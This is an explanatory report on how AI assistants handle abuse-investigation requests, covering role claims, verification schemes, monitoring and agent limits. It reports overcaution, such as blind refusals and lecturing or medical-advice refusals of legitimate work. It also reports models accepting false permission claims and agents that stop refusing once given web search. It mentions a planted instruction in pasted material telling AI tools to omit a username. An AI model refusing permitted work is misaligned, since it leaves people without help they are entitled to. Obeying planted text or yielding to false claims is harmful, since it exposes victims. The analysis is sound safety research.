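Anthropic's experts found that the model sometimes accepted an academic or protective purpose in these conversations and gave specific details about grooming tactics. Anthropic argues that these details would give an offender little extra help, because published advice on protecting children is just as detailed. If so, some of these answers may be what a new charity analyst needs, and the test may be wrongly scoring them as failures.

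The tests on tracking and surveillance resemble the freelancer's requests for a location and an address. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 did worse on them than Mythos 5. Across several subjects, reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, or relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports an improvement, that the model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in the conversation, which matters because an assistant can't take back an address it has given out.

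Anthropic also measures how readily its models accept claims of permission that they can't verify. In about 4,100 simulated investigations, one model probes the tested model's behaviour and another scores it. Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims more readily than Opus 5 and about as readily as Mythos 5, so false claims can still weaken a model's safeguards. But the scenarios cover many subjects, and Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, so they don't show how often a false claim to be a journalist would succeed.

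These results are slightly out of date because Anthropic released a successor on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations drawn from real use, including cases that earlier models handled poorly, so error rates are higher than in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6, gave more help with legitimate ones, and added fewer judgemental warnings.

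OpenAI separately tested conversations in which no single message reveals harmful intent but the whole conversation may. Astra improved on these tests too, but they covered self-harm and violence, not requests to identify or find someone. OpenAI can also give the model safety signals from a user's other conversations, and it trained Astra so that it can refuse more when a user has been flagged as high-risk. A record of behaviour is better evidence than a job title, but an investigator who asks about grooming every day may build up a record that looks like an offender's.

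Users can also get refusals that these tests don't count. Anthropic ran its harmlessness tests without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, and those safeguards can block a request that the model would have answered. Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A reporter whose request fails may not be able to tell whether the model or a safeguard stopped it.

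### Whether models follow their developers' rules

A model can have low error rates and still break its developer's published rules, for example by lecturing a user it was right to refuse. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against 118 statements taken from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test prompts for each statement, 2,360 in all, and language models judged whether each answer followed the statement. The study focused on whether a company's model followed the company's own rules when the company's own model was the judge.

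In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64% of the time. They put GPT-4.1's rate of following OpenAI's rules at 79% in their introduction and 74% in their results. They chose prompts that would produce both good and bad answers, so Claude probably didn't break Anthropic's rules as often as 16% of the time in ordinary use. Some judges were also stricter than others, which makes small differences between companies hard to interpret.

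OpenAI's rules at the time called for short refusals without preaching. Claude models followed OpenAI's rules well overall but did poorly on this one, because many of their refusals were long and could seem judgemental. Honest investigators, such as freelancers, may therefore feel lectured when a model refuses to help them.

All the models in SpecEval are now out of date, and OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their documents. Anthropic's 2026 audit includes a score for actions that clearly violate Claude's current constitution. On the audit's broader measure of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, so newer models don't always do better. Anthropic still used one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, as the judge.

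### What the graders can miss

Automated graders make large tests affordable, but they may handle context badly. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 models used as safety judges. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing assumptions. A judge that treats every detailed answer about grooming as dangerous could therefore mark down a good answer to a child protection charity.

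One possible remedy is to tell the judge about the user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes a test of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in which a judge scored answers on a seven-point scale, either for a generic user or for a user with a specific profile. The profile helps the judge assess whether advice suits a vulnerable person. This method works less well for claimed roles, because the judge receives the profile as fact, while the assistant has only the user's word for it.

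People also disagree about how models should respond. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) reports a survey in which one request asked for common gaslighting tactics so that the user could check whether someone was manipulating them. After the researchers explained the risks of both answering and refusing, 49.5% of respondents favoured answering, and the rest were unsure or preferred a refusal. Labelling such a request "legitimate" in a benchmark therefore means taking a side on a question that divided respondents.

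### Refusals as users describe them

In the same survey, 66.3% of respondents said that a model had refused a request of theirs that they considered legitimate. Someone refused only once in years of use would be included in that figure, so it doesn't measure how often models refuse legitimate requests.

First-hand accounts from reporters, moderators or survivors who were refused help with abuse-related work are hard to find. The closest are in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which includes anecdotes from people who use chatbots for mental health support. One user was talking about how alcohol affects people differently as they age, and the model replied that it couldn't give medical advice. Another user wanted the model to ask what a person means before refusing. Mental health professionals in the study similarly said that a clinician would look for the need behind a request.

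A parent who pastes a chat log from a child's phone could have the same experience if the model reacts to the subject and overlooks the question. These anecdotes can't show how often that happens.

### A test closer to abuse investigations

The controlled experiments on professions cover law and computer security. The tests on child safety and surveillance don't vary the role while keeping the request the same. A more direct test could use the freelancer's 40 messages and send each of the four requests separately many times, with the user claiming to be a journalist, a parent or a charity analyst, or giving no role. Human experts would score the answers.

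If a model gave the address only to the journalist, or refused the evidence advice only to the parent, the test would show a specific fault that an overall refusal rate would not. Answers about the photo of the house would be harder to score, and the experts would have to agree beforehand on how precise a location the assistant may give.

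## Checking a role outside the conversation

A user's claim to a role is better evidence if someone else has confirmed it. A newspaper can vouch for its reporters when it sets up a research tool for them. AI companies already vet some security teams and biologists, then relax a model's safeguards for them. In principle, a press association could also issue a digital card that proves membership without revealing the member's name.

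### When an employer vouches for its staff

When a newspaper's system prompt describes every user as a staff reporter, that description is better evidence if users must log in with staff accounts, because the newspaper knows whom it employs and can close the accounts of people who leave. But if a whole office shares one password, some users may not be staff reporters, and the model can't tell which ones.

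When a charity runs a chatbot that anyone can open, an accurate description of the charity in the system prompt is a reason to expect questions from frightened parents. It doesn't show that the person asking is a parent, let alone a member of staff.

When someone uses an organisation's account, the AI company does part of the check. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that Anthropic approves the organisation, whose administrator then chooses who gets the extra permissions. Some programs cap the number of users, and the whole group loses access if the organisation exceeds the cap. OpenAI may also verify a large customer as an organisation instead of checking each employee's identity. If the customer is a newspaper, the AI company relies on it to know who its reporters are. If a reporter misuses the tool, the company can suspend the newspaper's account. Whether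 the victim can also sue the newspaper depends on national law.

A commissioning editor could vouch for a freelancer, much as the head of a laboratory vouches for researchers under a scheme in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. The head proves their position and can then add the laboratory's researchers to a plan, though the scheme provides usage, not looser safeguards. This approach wouldn't help a freelancer who hasn't sold the story yet and so has no editor.

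### Trusted access in cybersecurity and biology

Under trusted access, an AI company checks users' identity and work, then gives them abilities that it withholds from the public. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the April expansion of OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme as a shift from restricting models towards verifying people. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and promises objective criteria and more automated checks. By September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the scheme, now called Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

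OpenAI divides Daybreak into two tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three.

| Tier | Who can apply | Some entry conditions | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals: identity check, paid plan, hardware security key | Defensive work, such as analysing malware |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification | Authorised attacks on test systems, using specialised models |
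| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of the work | Defensive work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of past work, staff background checks | Authorised attacks and tools for them |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |

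Passing the first check may unlock very little. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced security work with its ordinary safeguards and 2% in the Daybreak Blue version, while the specialised model in Daybreak Red responded to 95%. OpenAI intends Blue for less dangerous work, where it may help more, but on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue approval doesn't reduce refusals. These figures don't measure how often verified users abuse their access.

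Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team decisions were taking longer in the autumn. It prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

In biology, only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI has offered its specialised model to eligible organisations worldwide since September (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

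OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers its general models, puts much of the responsibility on the customer. The applicant's research must fit its institution's mission. OpenAI asks about controls against misuse by staff, channels for reporting misconduct, and a named person who oversees access. Customers must tell OpenAI about suspected misuse within 24 hours. They must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms, unless the customer is a government body that can't legally agree to this.

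A similar clause could ruin a small charity if one analyst misused the system. It would also give the AI company less financial reason to choose applicants carefully.

### No equivalent for abuse investigators

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have a comparable scheme for journalists, OSINT investigators or child protection charities. OpenAI offers news organisations training, and its *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms* says more than 50 American news organisations can also get business accounts and credit. This support may help them read court files faster, but it is different from vetting a reporter and then relaxing a safeguard.

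The closest precedent in child protection is the British scheme for authorised testers, but it covers testing AI models, not tracing the members of a chat group. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions the Internet Watch Foundation as a charity that ministers could designate as a tester.

A scheme for verifying investigators would be harder to design than one for security testers. A tester can get permission from the system's owner, and Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority has approved each test. A reporter can't ask an abuse network for permission, so the best available substitute is approval from someone on the reporter's own side, such as an editor.

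### How a digital press card could work

Suppose a press association issues a freelancer a digital card containing a name, a nationality, a membership and an expiry date. The association adds a random string to each fact, computes a hash of the result and signs the list of hashes. To prove membership, the freelancer's phone sends an AI company the signed list, the membership, the expiry date and the random strings for those two facts. The company recomputes the two hashes, finds them in the list and checks the signature. The list also includes the hash of the name, but the company can't test guesses against it without the name's random string.

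The signed list is the same every time, so the company could still recognise the card in later conversations. If the company compared records with the association, the two could identify the freelancer. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the phone prove mathematically that it holds a validly signed card without sending the list or the signature.

Someone other than the member can still use a card like this, because members can lend it, sell it or lose the phone it is stored on. The better the system hides who used a card, the harder it is to trace misuse. One compromise is to give each card a pseudonym that stays the same within one service, so that the AI company can block the card without learning the member's name.

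The AI company would also have to choose which associations to trust. If it accepted any organisation that called itself a press association, a hunter group could found one, but accepting only established ones would mean deciding who counts as a journalist. It is also unclear who would be liable if a cardholder stalked someone, since the association could reasonably say it had vouched only for membership.

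### Real police officers with false reasons

Someone whose job has been correctly verified may still be a stalker. A police officer in Haines City, Florida, faces two charges over 717 searches for his estranged wife's car in a licence-plate camera system run by Flock. WSB-TV's *Affidavit* reports that he ran them between September 2024 and June 2026, including 280 in one month. He allegedly gave reasons such as theft, drug possession and reckless driving, but investigators found that his wife had never been part of a criminal investigation. He said he had wanted to know where his children were. He told his supervisor about the searches in August 2026, after his wife told him that The Washington Post was preparing a story.

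The officer was a real police officer, so checking his role would not have revealed a problem, though checking his reasons might have. Flock has since said it will require a criminal case number for every search and automatically review searches for abnormal activity.

Officers can also fake case numbers. FOX 35 Orlando's *Sumter County sheriff's detective fired, arrested over alleged database misuse* reports that a detective allegedly used unrelated case numbers and created false records to disguise personal searches. An internal audit still found irregular activity. A case number is therefore useful mainly if someone opens the file and checks that it involves the person who was searched for.

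Internal police checks seem to miss a lot of abuse. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* lists dozens of cases in the United States. Most came to light after victims complained, and only a few through internal investigations. The institute, which is suing two cities over these cameras, relied on media reports and public records, so its list can't show what share of officers abuse the system and would miss anyone who wasn't caught.

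Some of the listed cases involve other weaknesses that an AI scheme would share. An officer in Indianapolis allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. San Jose's police fired an officer who had allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim on behalf of her abuser. A verified reporter could likewise misuse their access on behalf of a friend.

Reporters and victims discovered several of the cases by reading search logs that local governments had published. A newspaper can't copy this safeguard, because a public list of the people it was investigating would warn suspects and might expose sources. It could instead attach a story number to each sensitive request and have an editor who didn't make the requests compare a sample with the story files.

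The newspaper might be able to keep that log itself. Anthropic is preparing a system that runs automated safety monitoring on records in the customer's own storage. But a court could still demand the log from the newspaper, or a hacker could steal it.

### People whom verification leaves out

Verification is easiest for people who are backed by an institution. In both cybersecurity schemes, individuals can apply only for the lowest tier. Anthropic doesn't offer its scheme on free accounts, and OpenAI asks individuals to buy a physical security key. A freelancer could meet these conditions, at some cost. A survivor who wants help with records about their own abuser has no employer to vouch for them, and may not want to send a technology company a passport and a selfie.

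Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues in detail for verification but accepts that it could exclude legitimate people in countries where the right certificates don't exist. Wybitul suggests approving these people manually. A human reviewer could phone an editor or a women's refuge, which an assistant usually can't do during a conversation. But manual checks take time, and a reviewer who relied only on a well-written application would be no better able than the assistant to confirm the person's role.

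Reporters under hostile governments face a greater danger. The government can refuse them a press card, and an identity check links their legal name to their questions. If a reporter is investigating abuse by senior police officers, the police could use a record of those questions to decide whom to arrest and to work out who may have talked. The AI company could delete such records quickly, but auditors would then have less evidence of misuse.

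### Watching accounts over time

An AI company can also give people access without checking their role and monitor how they use it. Someone who asks about the street, car and gym of the same woman over three weeks looks different from someone who sorts messages from 40 strangers. The first person may have a good explanation, but a pattern of use is harder to fake than a job title, and honest users don't have to submit identity documents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends combining monitoring with checks on identity and intended use, and penalising users who let unauthorised people into their accounts.

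The main weakness of monitoring is that it often works too late. A stalker who wants one address may need only one request to get it. A banned user can open a new account. OpenAI also warns that it can see less when customers reach its models through another company's platform, or when it has agreed not to retain their data. Even when data is retained, it may be deleted too soon to show a pattern. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default, and a user who asked about someone once a month would leave only one or two requests in that time.

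False alarms are another problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 accounts are harmful, and a system flags eight of them along with 5% of the honest ones. About 50 of the 58 flagged accounts, or 86%, would belong to honest users. A flag like this could justify a human review or a temporary limit on sensitive requests, but not an automatic ban. Reviewers make mistakes too. If the Jane Doe complaint is accurate, OpenAI restored her stalker's account a day after suspending it.

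### Whether to verify people or ignore roles

Wybitul's best argument is that an AI company could ask for verification only when it would otherwise refuse. Honest users could then accept the refusal, as they do now, or prove who they are and get an answer. Identity services charge less than $2 per user.

Checking press cards could reduce the risk substantially. Suppose that, of the 1,000 hypothetical senders described earlier, 30% of the 990 honest ones and 3% of the 10 harmful ones can show a valid card. The harmful share would fall from 1% among all senders to about 0.1% among cardholders. That is below the 0.25% threshold for giving out a home address, which a typed claim was unlikely to meet. But the 693 honest senders without a card would still be refused. If more than about 7% of harmful senders had a card, the harmful share among cardholders would exceed the threshold, and the police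 cases are a reason not to assume that the figure would be lower.

A rule that ignores roles treats survivors and staff reporters alike. It creates no register of who investigates whom and gives nobody a reason to steal a press card. It also avoids the risk that companies will refuse anonymous users more often once they can tell those users to get verified. Wybitul accepts that requiring verification for answers that are now freely available would burden legitimate users, but estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. A rule covering every question about child abuse might also affect few queries, but many of them would come from parents and survivors.

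An AI assistant can ignore roles and still respond well to most of what investigators need. It should explain how to preserve evidence to anyone who asks, and it should never provide CSAM, even to a verified journalist. Verification could make more difference to requests such as finding the exact street in a photo, because a reporter may have a good reason to ask and a stalker could do serious harm with the answer. The case for verification is weaker when someone asks for a home address, because reporters seldom need one.

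## Building an answer, step by step

To answer the freelancer, an AI assistant can first split the message into separate tasks and consider what each answer would give the user that they didn't already have. It can then consider the user's claimed role, which mostly affects how it helps.

### Four groups of tasks

This table is a proposal, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sorts requests exactly this way. It draws on both companies' rules, the recorded misuse, and the threshold rule, under which a small chance of serious harm can outweigh a larger chance of a small benefit.

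| Group | Task | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Help anyone | Tasks that reveal nothing about a particular person | Methods in general, law, evidence handling, personal safety, coping with distressing material, drafting |
| Help within limits | Work on material the user supplies, or on organisations and public roles | Sorting a chat log, reading a charity's accounts, finding a press office |
| Redirect | Identifying or locating a private person | Naming an account holder, finding a home, matching a face |
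| Always refuse | Sexual content involving minors, routes to it, unmasking victims | Writing such content, finding a forum that trades it, uncovering a blurred face |

A general explanation of how reporters check where a photo was taken belongs in the first group. A stalker could learn something from it, but books and free courses teach the same methods, so the assistant adds little. If the user attaches a photo of a particular house and asks where it is, the assistant should redirect the user.

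When the user supplies the material, the assistant should above all avoid adding private facts. Company filings sometimes contain a director's home address, for example, and the assistant can leave it out without weakening its analysis of the company. It should also notice when nearly all the material is about one person, because a timeline of 300 posts by the same woman would record her habits.

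The ban on sexual content involving minors also covers directions for getting it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids a model even to offer other ways of obtaining such content. A protective purpose doesn't lift the ban. Askell and colleagues give the example of an operator who wants sexual writing about minors to train software that detects CSAM, and say Claude should still refuse.

Unmasking victims belongs in the last group because right and wrong answers both do harm, as with the faces in the Epstein files. Repeating the name of a survivor who has chosen to speak publicly doesn't unmask anyone.

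All four groups include requests about child abuse, so the subject alone can't tell the assistant what to do.

### The freelancer's request, answered

Suppose the three usernames are Heron, Mallow and Tinker, and Heron is the group's administrator. For (a), the assistant can count who wrote to whom.

| From | To | Messages | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | Mallow | 11 | Lifts and meeting times |
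| Mallow | Heron | 6 | Replies, two about paying a company |
| Tinker | Heron | 3 | Requests to join a second group |
| All three | Whole group | 20 | Greetings, jokes and a football match |

A full version would list the message numbers behind each row so that the freelancer could check them. The assistant could add:

> Heron and Mallow exchange 17 of the 40 messages. Tinker writes to Heron three times and gets no direct reply in this extract. Nothing here shows what the lifts or the payment were for, and messages may be missing in between.

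The pasted text might also contain a line addressed to AI tools, such as an instruction to leave Heron out of any summary. Both companies tell their models to treat instructions in supplied material as information, not commands. So the assistant should keep Heron in the map and point out the line, because a reporter would want to know that somebody had planted it.

The advice for (b) is the same for everyone:

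> Keep the original messages, and export the whole conversation with dates and account names if that's lawful. Save one copy that you never edit, and work from another. Note when and how you got each item, and record a hash of each file. If you come across sexual images of children, stop looking, don't copy them, and report where you saw them.

The assistant can then offer to set up the log.

For (c), it can give a region and stop there:

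> The photo seems to show northern England, though I'm not certain. I won't narrow down the location further, because the place looks like someone's home. You can report what you've found to your local police.

If the freelancer then names a street and asks whether it's the right one, the assistant should decline that too, because confirming a guess would reveal as much as finding the street.

Part (d) gets a refusal and two other ways forward:

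> I won't identify the administrator or look for their home address, no matter who asks. You can send them your questions through the Heron account. If you think they've committed a crime, you can report it to the police, who can seek the account records from the platform. I can draft the questions and the police report now.

Most of the combined reply is help that a staff reporter, a parent or a charity analyst could use. A stalker would learn from it only that the house may be in northern England.

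### When one fact changes

If a newspaper runs the tool, its system prompt might include Askell and colleagues' example instruction, "Trust the user's claims about their occupation and adjust your responses appropriately." Claude could then treat the freelancer as a journalist. The answer to (c) would change most. If an editor reviews the work, Claude might help identify the neighbourhood in the photo so the newspaper can check whether the photo is genuine. But the instruction doesn't establish who lives in the house, so it isn't a reason to give out the address. On an OpenAI model, even the answer to (c) might not change, because the privacy rule would still apply.

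Now suppose there is no newspaper, and the user mentions while explaining message 12 that Mallow used to live with them. Even the region could help someone find a former partner who has moved away, so the assistant should withhold it. It should also stop working on the map, which might show which friends Mallow would stay with. The assistant should be cautious about the photo from the start, because a user may mention the relationship only after getting the location.

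The advice on evidence should stay, because Mallow may have abused the user, who may need to keep threatening messages. The assistant can suggest the police, a domestic abuse service or a family lawyer without deciding which of the two is the abuser. If the dispute is about children, a lawyer can explain how a court might deal with it without disclosing where the other parent lives.

A question about a victim can sound protective. Suppose message 23 mentions a girl, and the user asks which school she attends so that they can warn the head teacher. The assistant should decline to identify the school and suggest telling the police or the local child protection service, who can contact the school. A reporter who wants to interview a survivor can ask a lawyer or a support charity to pass on an invitation. The survivor can ignore the invitation without the reporter learning their name.

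If the user asks about avoiding detection, the answer depends on who is hiding and from whom. A reporter who fears the network needs advice on securing accounts, keeping a home address private and telling a colleague about meetings. A reporter investigating the police under a hostile government may need to protect sources from the authorities. Models may handle such requests badly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a paper on how models decline requests, cites work by Pattison and colleagues on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade rules even if the rules are unjust or absurd.

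But if the user asks how group members avoid the police, or how to clear a phone before officers examine it, the assistant should decline. For the phone question, it can suggest talking to a lawyer. It should also reconsider the map, which could help a member of the group.

Finally, suppose message 38 reads, "Bring her tonight." The most urgent advice now has to come first:

> Call the emergency services now. Read them message 38, give them the usernames and offer them the photo. Don't contact anyone in the group, because that could warn them.

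The map and the letter to the administrator can wait. The assistant should leave finding the house to the police, who can use the photo along with records that neither the user nor the assistant has. Minutes may matter, but the assistant could easily name the wrong street, and a user who went there would lose time and might frighten a stranger. A stalker could also have written message 38 himself.

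### Declining one part

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* summarises a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues, in which users often found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or suggested an alternative. It also cites Zheng and colleagues (2025), who found that people viewed unexplained refusals more negatively than replies that gave safe general information and left out the dangerous details. Both studies measured what users thought of the replies, not whether the replies helped anyone complete a task.

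The most pleasant reply may not be the most useful one. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compares five response styles, from direct refusal to full compliance. One, partial compliance, gives general information without any sign of a refusal, which the paper calls "an illusion of compliance". If the freelancer asks for the administrator's name and gets a pleasant paragraph about how usernames work, they may conclude that the assistant searched and found nothing. The assistant should say plainly that it is withholding the name.

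The assistant should then help with whatever the user was trying to achieve. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone wants to forge a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model declines, but offers to explain how to appeal a decision, find a patient advocate or approach the hospital's billing department. The freelancer probably wants to get the administrator's side of the story and publish something accurate, and the assistant can help with both.

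A good alternative to giving out an address is to refer the user to someone who will check the request before acting on it. The alternative shouldn't help the user find the same address another way, as the hints Sherman got from Gemini and ChatGPT could. OpenAI counts it as a mistake if a model refuses to help with a bomb and then supplies the calculation anyway, and a refusal that directs the user to a people-search site has much the same fault.

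The police can investigate a crime, and a hotline can take reports of abuse images. A lawyer can advise on what a reporter may safely publish. An editor can decide whether a story is worth pursuing and find people to check it. A freelancer without an editor could use help writing a one-page pitch that explains what the messages show, what remains unconfirmed and why the administrator's identity matters. If an editor commissions the story, the newspaper's staff and lawyers can try to establish who the administrator is.

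The explanation should be about the request rather than the user, because suggesting that the user might be a stalker would insult almost everyone who reads it. For example, the assistant can say "This looks like someone's home", which is true whoever is asking. It should also avoid quoting the suspicious phrase, since a liar would learn to leave it out next time.

### Whether to ask about purpose

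OpenAI forbids its model from asking questions whose answers would decide whether it refuses a request. The rule mainly helps honest people. Without it, a survivor might have to describe their abuse to a machine just to get help with a form.

An assistant that never asks questions may help with something it has misunderstood. A question can also make an honest user reconsider. For example, a member of a group that hunts abusers may realise, when explaining why they want an address, that the police can find it without the group's help.

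The assistant can resolve much of this conflict by asking what the answer is for. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider a person's final goals as well as the immediate request, and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. For example, the assistant can ask whether the answer is for a police report or a published story. The reply changes the format and level of detail, and the assistant can safely accept either one.

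### Whether to name a suspect when the evidence is strong

A reporter may have connected the Heron account to a man through a payment record, a court exhibit and the man's own admission in the chat. If the assistant refuses to state the obvious conclusion from that evidence, it protects only the administrator, and children may be at risk while the story is delayed.

The argument on the other side is that the assistant has only the evidence the user chose to supply, and the payment record may be forged or the admission a joke. The assistant also answers far more people than any newspaper, so even a low error rate would lead it to accuse many innocent people. Before a newspaper names a man, it can spend weeks trying to disprove its story and ask him for comment, and he can sue if it makes a mistake.

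A reasonable compromise is to let the user propose the name and have the assistant test the case using only the evidence the user supplies. The assistant shouldn't search for more about the man or give a percentage for his guilt, because a score could make a weak accusation look expert, as allegedly happened with the reports on Jane Doe. If a published judgment already connects him to the account, the assistant can cite it.

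### Whether hunters should get less help than reporters

The case for giving hunters less help is based on their record, particularly the livestreams. But a rule against hunters would mostly affect those who are open about what they do, since the others could call themselves journalists. It would also deny help to a hunter who wants to put together a careful file for the police, which is what critics want hunters to do.

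Judging the user's plan makes more sense than judging their occupation. The assistant should help a hunter and a reporter equally with a dated summary of messages for the police. It should decline to script a broadcast confrontation at a suspect's home, even if the user works for a television company.

Hunters may also ask for help writing a decoy's messages. If the group expects the conversation to turn sexual, the assistant would be playing a child's part in it. It should always refuse to do this, even for a police officer using a public chatbot.

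### Agents that search for hours

An AI agent chooses its own searches and tools, and may take hundreds of steps before anyone reads the result. In tests by Chen and colleagues, letting models reason didn't change how often they refused requests to profile people, but most stopped refusing altogether once they had web search. A model's refusals in chat are therefore poor evidence of how it will behave as an agent.

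*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, considers agents the most capable approach. But it notes that researchers had tested them only on benign tasks and hadn't validated human oversight of them. It found only one measured hallucination rate for AI in OSINT, 4%. If an agent invented 4% of its statements and the errors were independent, a report with 50 statements would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) of containing at least one invention.

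One view is that agents deserve more freedom than a chatbot because they can check a claim against several records and log every step, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's browsing. The opposing view is that an agent can assemble a profile from searches that each look harmless, with nobody watching. The argument for more freedom seems stronger for searches through court files and company records, while the argument against it seems stronger for searches about private people.

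OpenAI's rules offer a way to separate the two. Before a long task, the model and the user should agree on its goals, its acceptable side effects and the points at which it must pause. OpenAI suggests recording the permitted tools, a time limit and a maximum cost, and any other agents that help must follow the same terms. For the company that Mallow mentions paying, the freelancer's agreement might look like this:

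| Term | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find out what the company does and who runs it |
| Sources | The 40 messages, company registers, published court judgments |
| Excluded | Contacting anyone, joining groups, downloading images, searching for private people |
| Limits | Four hours and $20 |
| Pause if | A child may be in danger, sexual material appears, or the next step would identify a private person |

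The exclusions matter because an agent can do harm before it writes its report. If it opens a page in an abuse forum, it may automatically copy illegal images. If it visits a suspect's website, it may alert him. OpenAI lists web requests that contain sensitive user data among the side effects a model should control. Leaving a name out of the report is not enough if the agent has already saved it in a log that the user can open. The agent therefore has to check before each search as well as before it answers.

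Mowshowitz points out that the 2026 Model Spec lowered the rule on side effects from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it. For example, a freelancer could tell the agent to accept the risk of alerting a suspect. But the privacy rule remains at root level, so the freelancer can't authorise a search for the administrator's home. The new version also tells models to treat side effects as real even if a task appears to be a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. An agent should therefore be careful with a woman's details even if the task looks like a training exercise.

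More pauses don't always make an agent safer. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm every trivial step may get into the habit of approving everything. The freelancer's agent can read a hundred company filings without asking, then stop to check with the freelancer when one of them leads to someone's home address.
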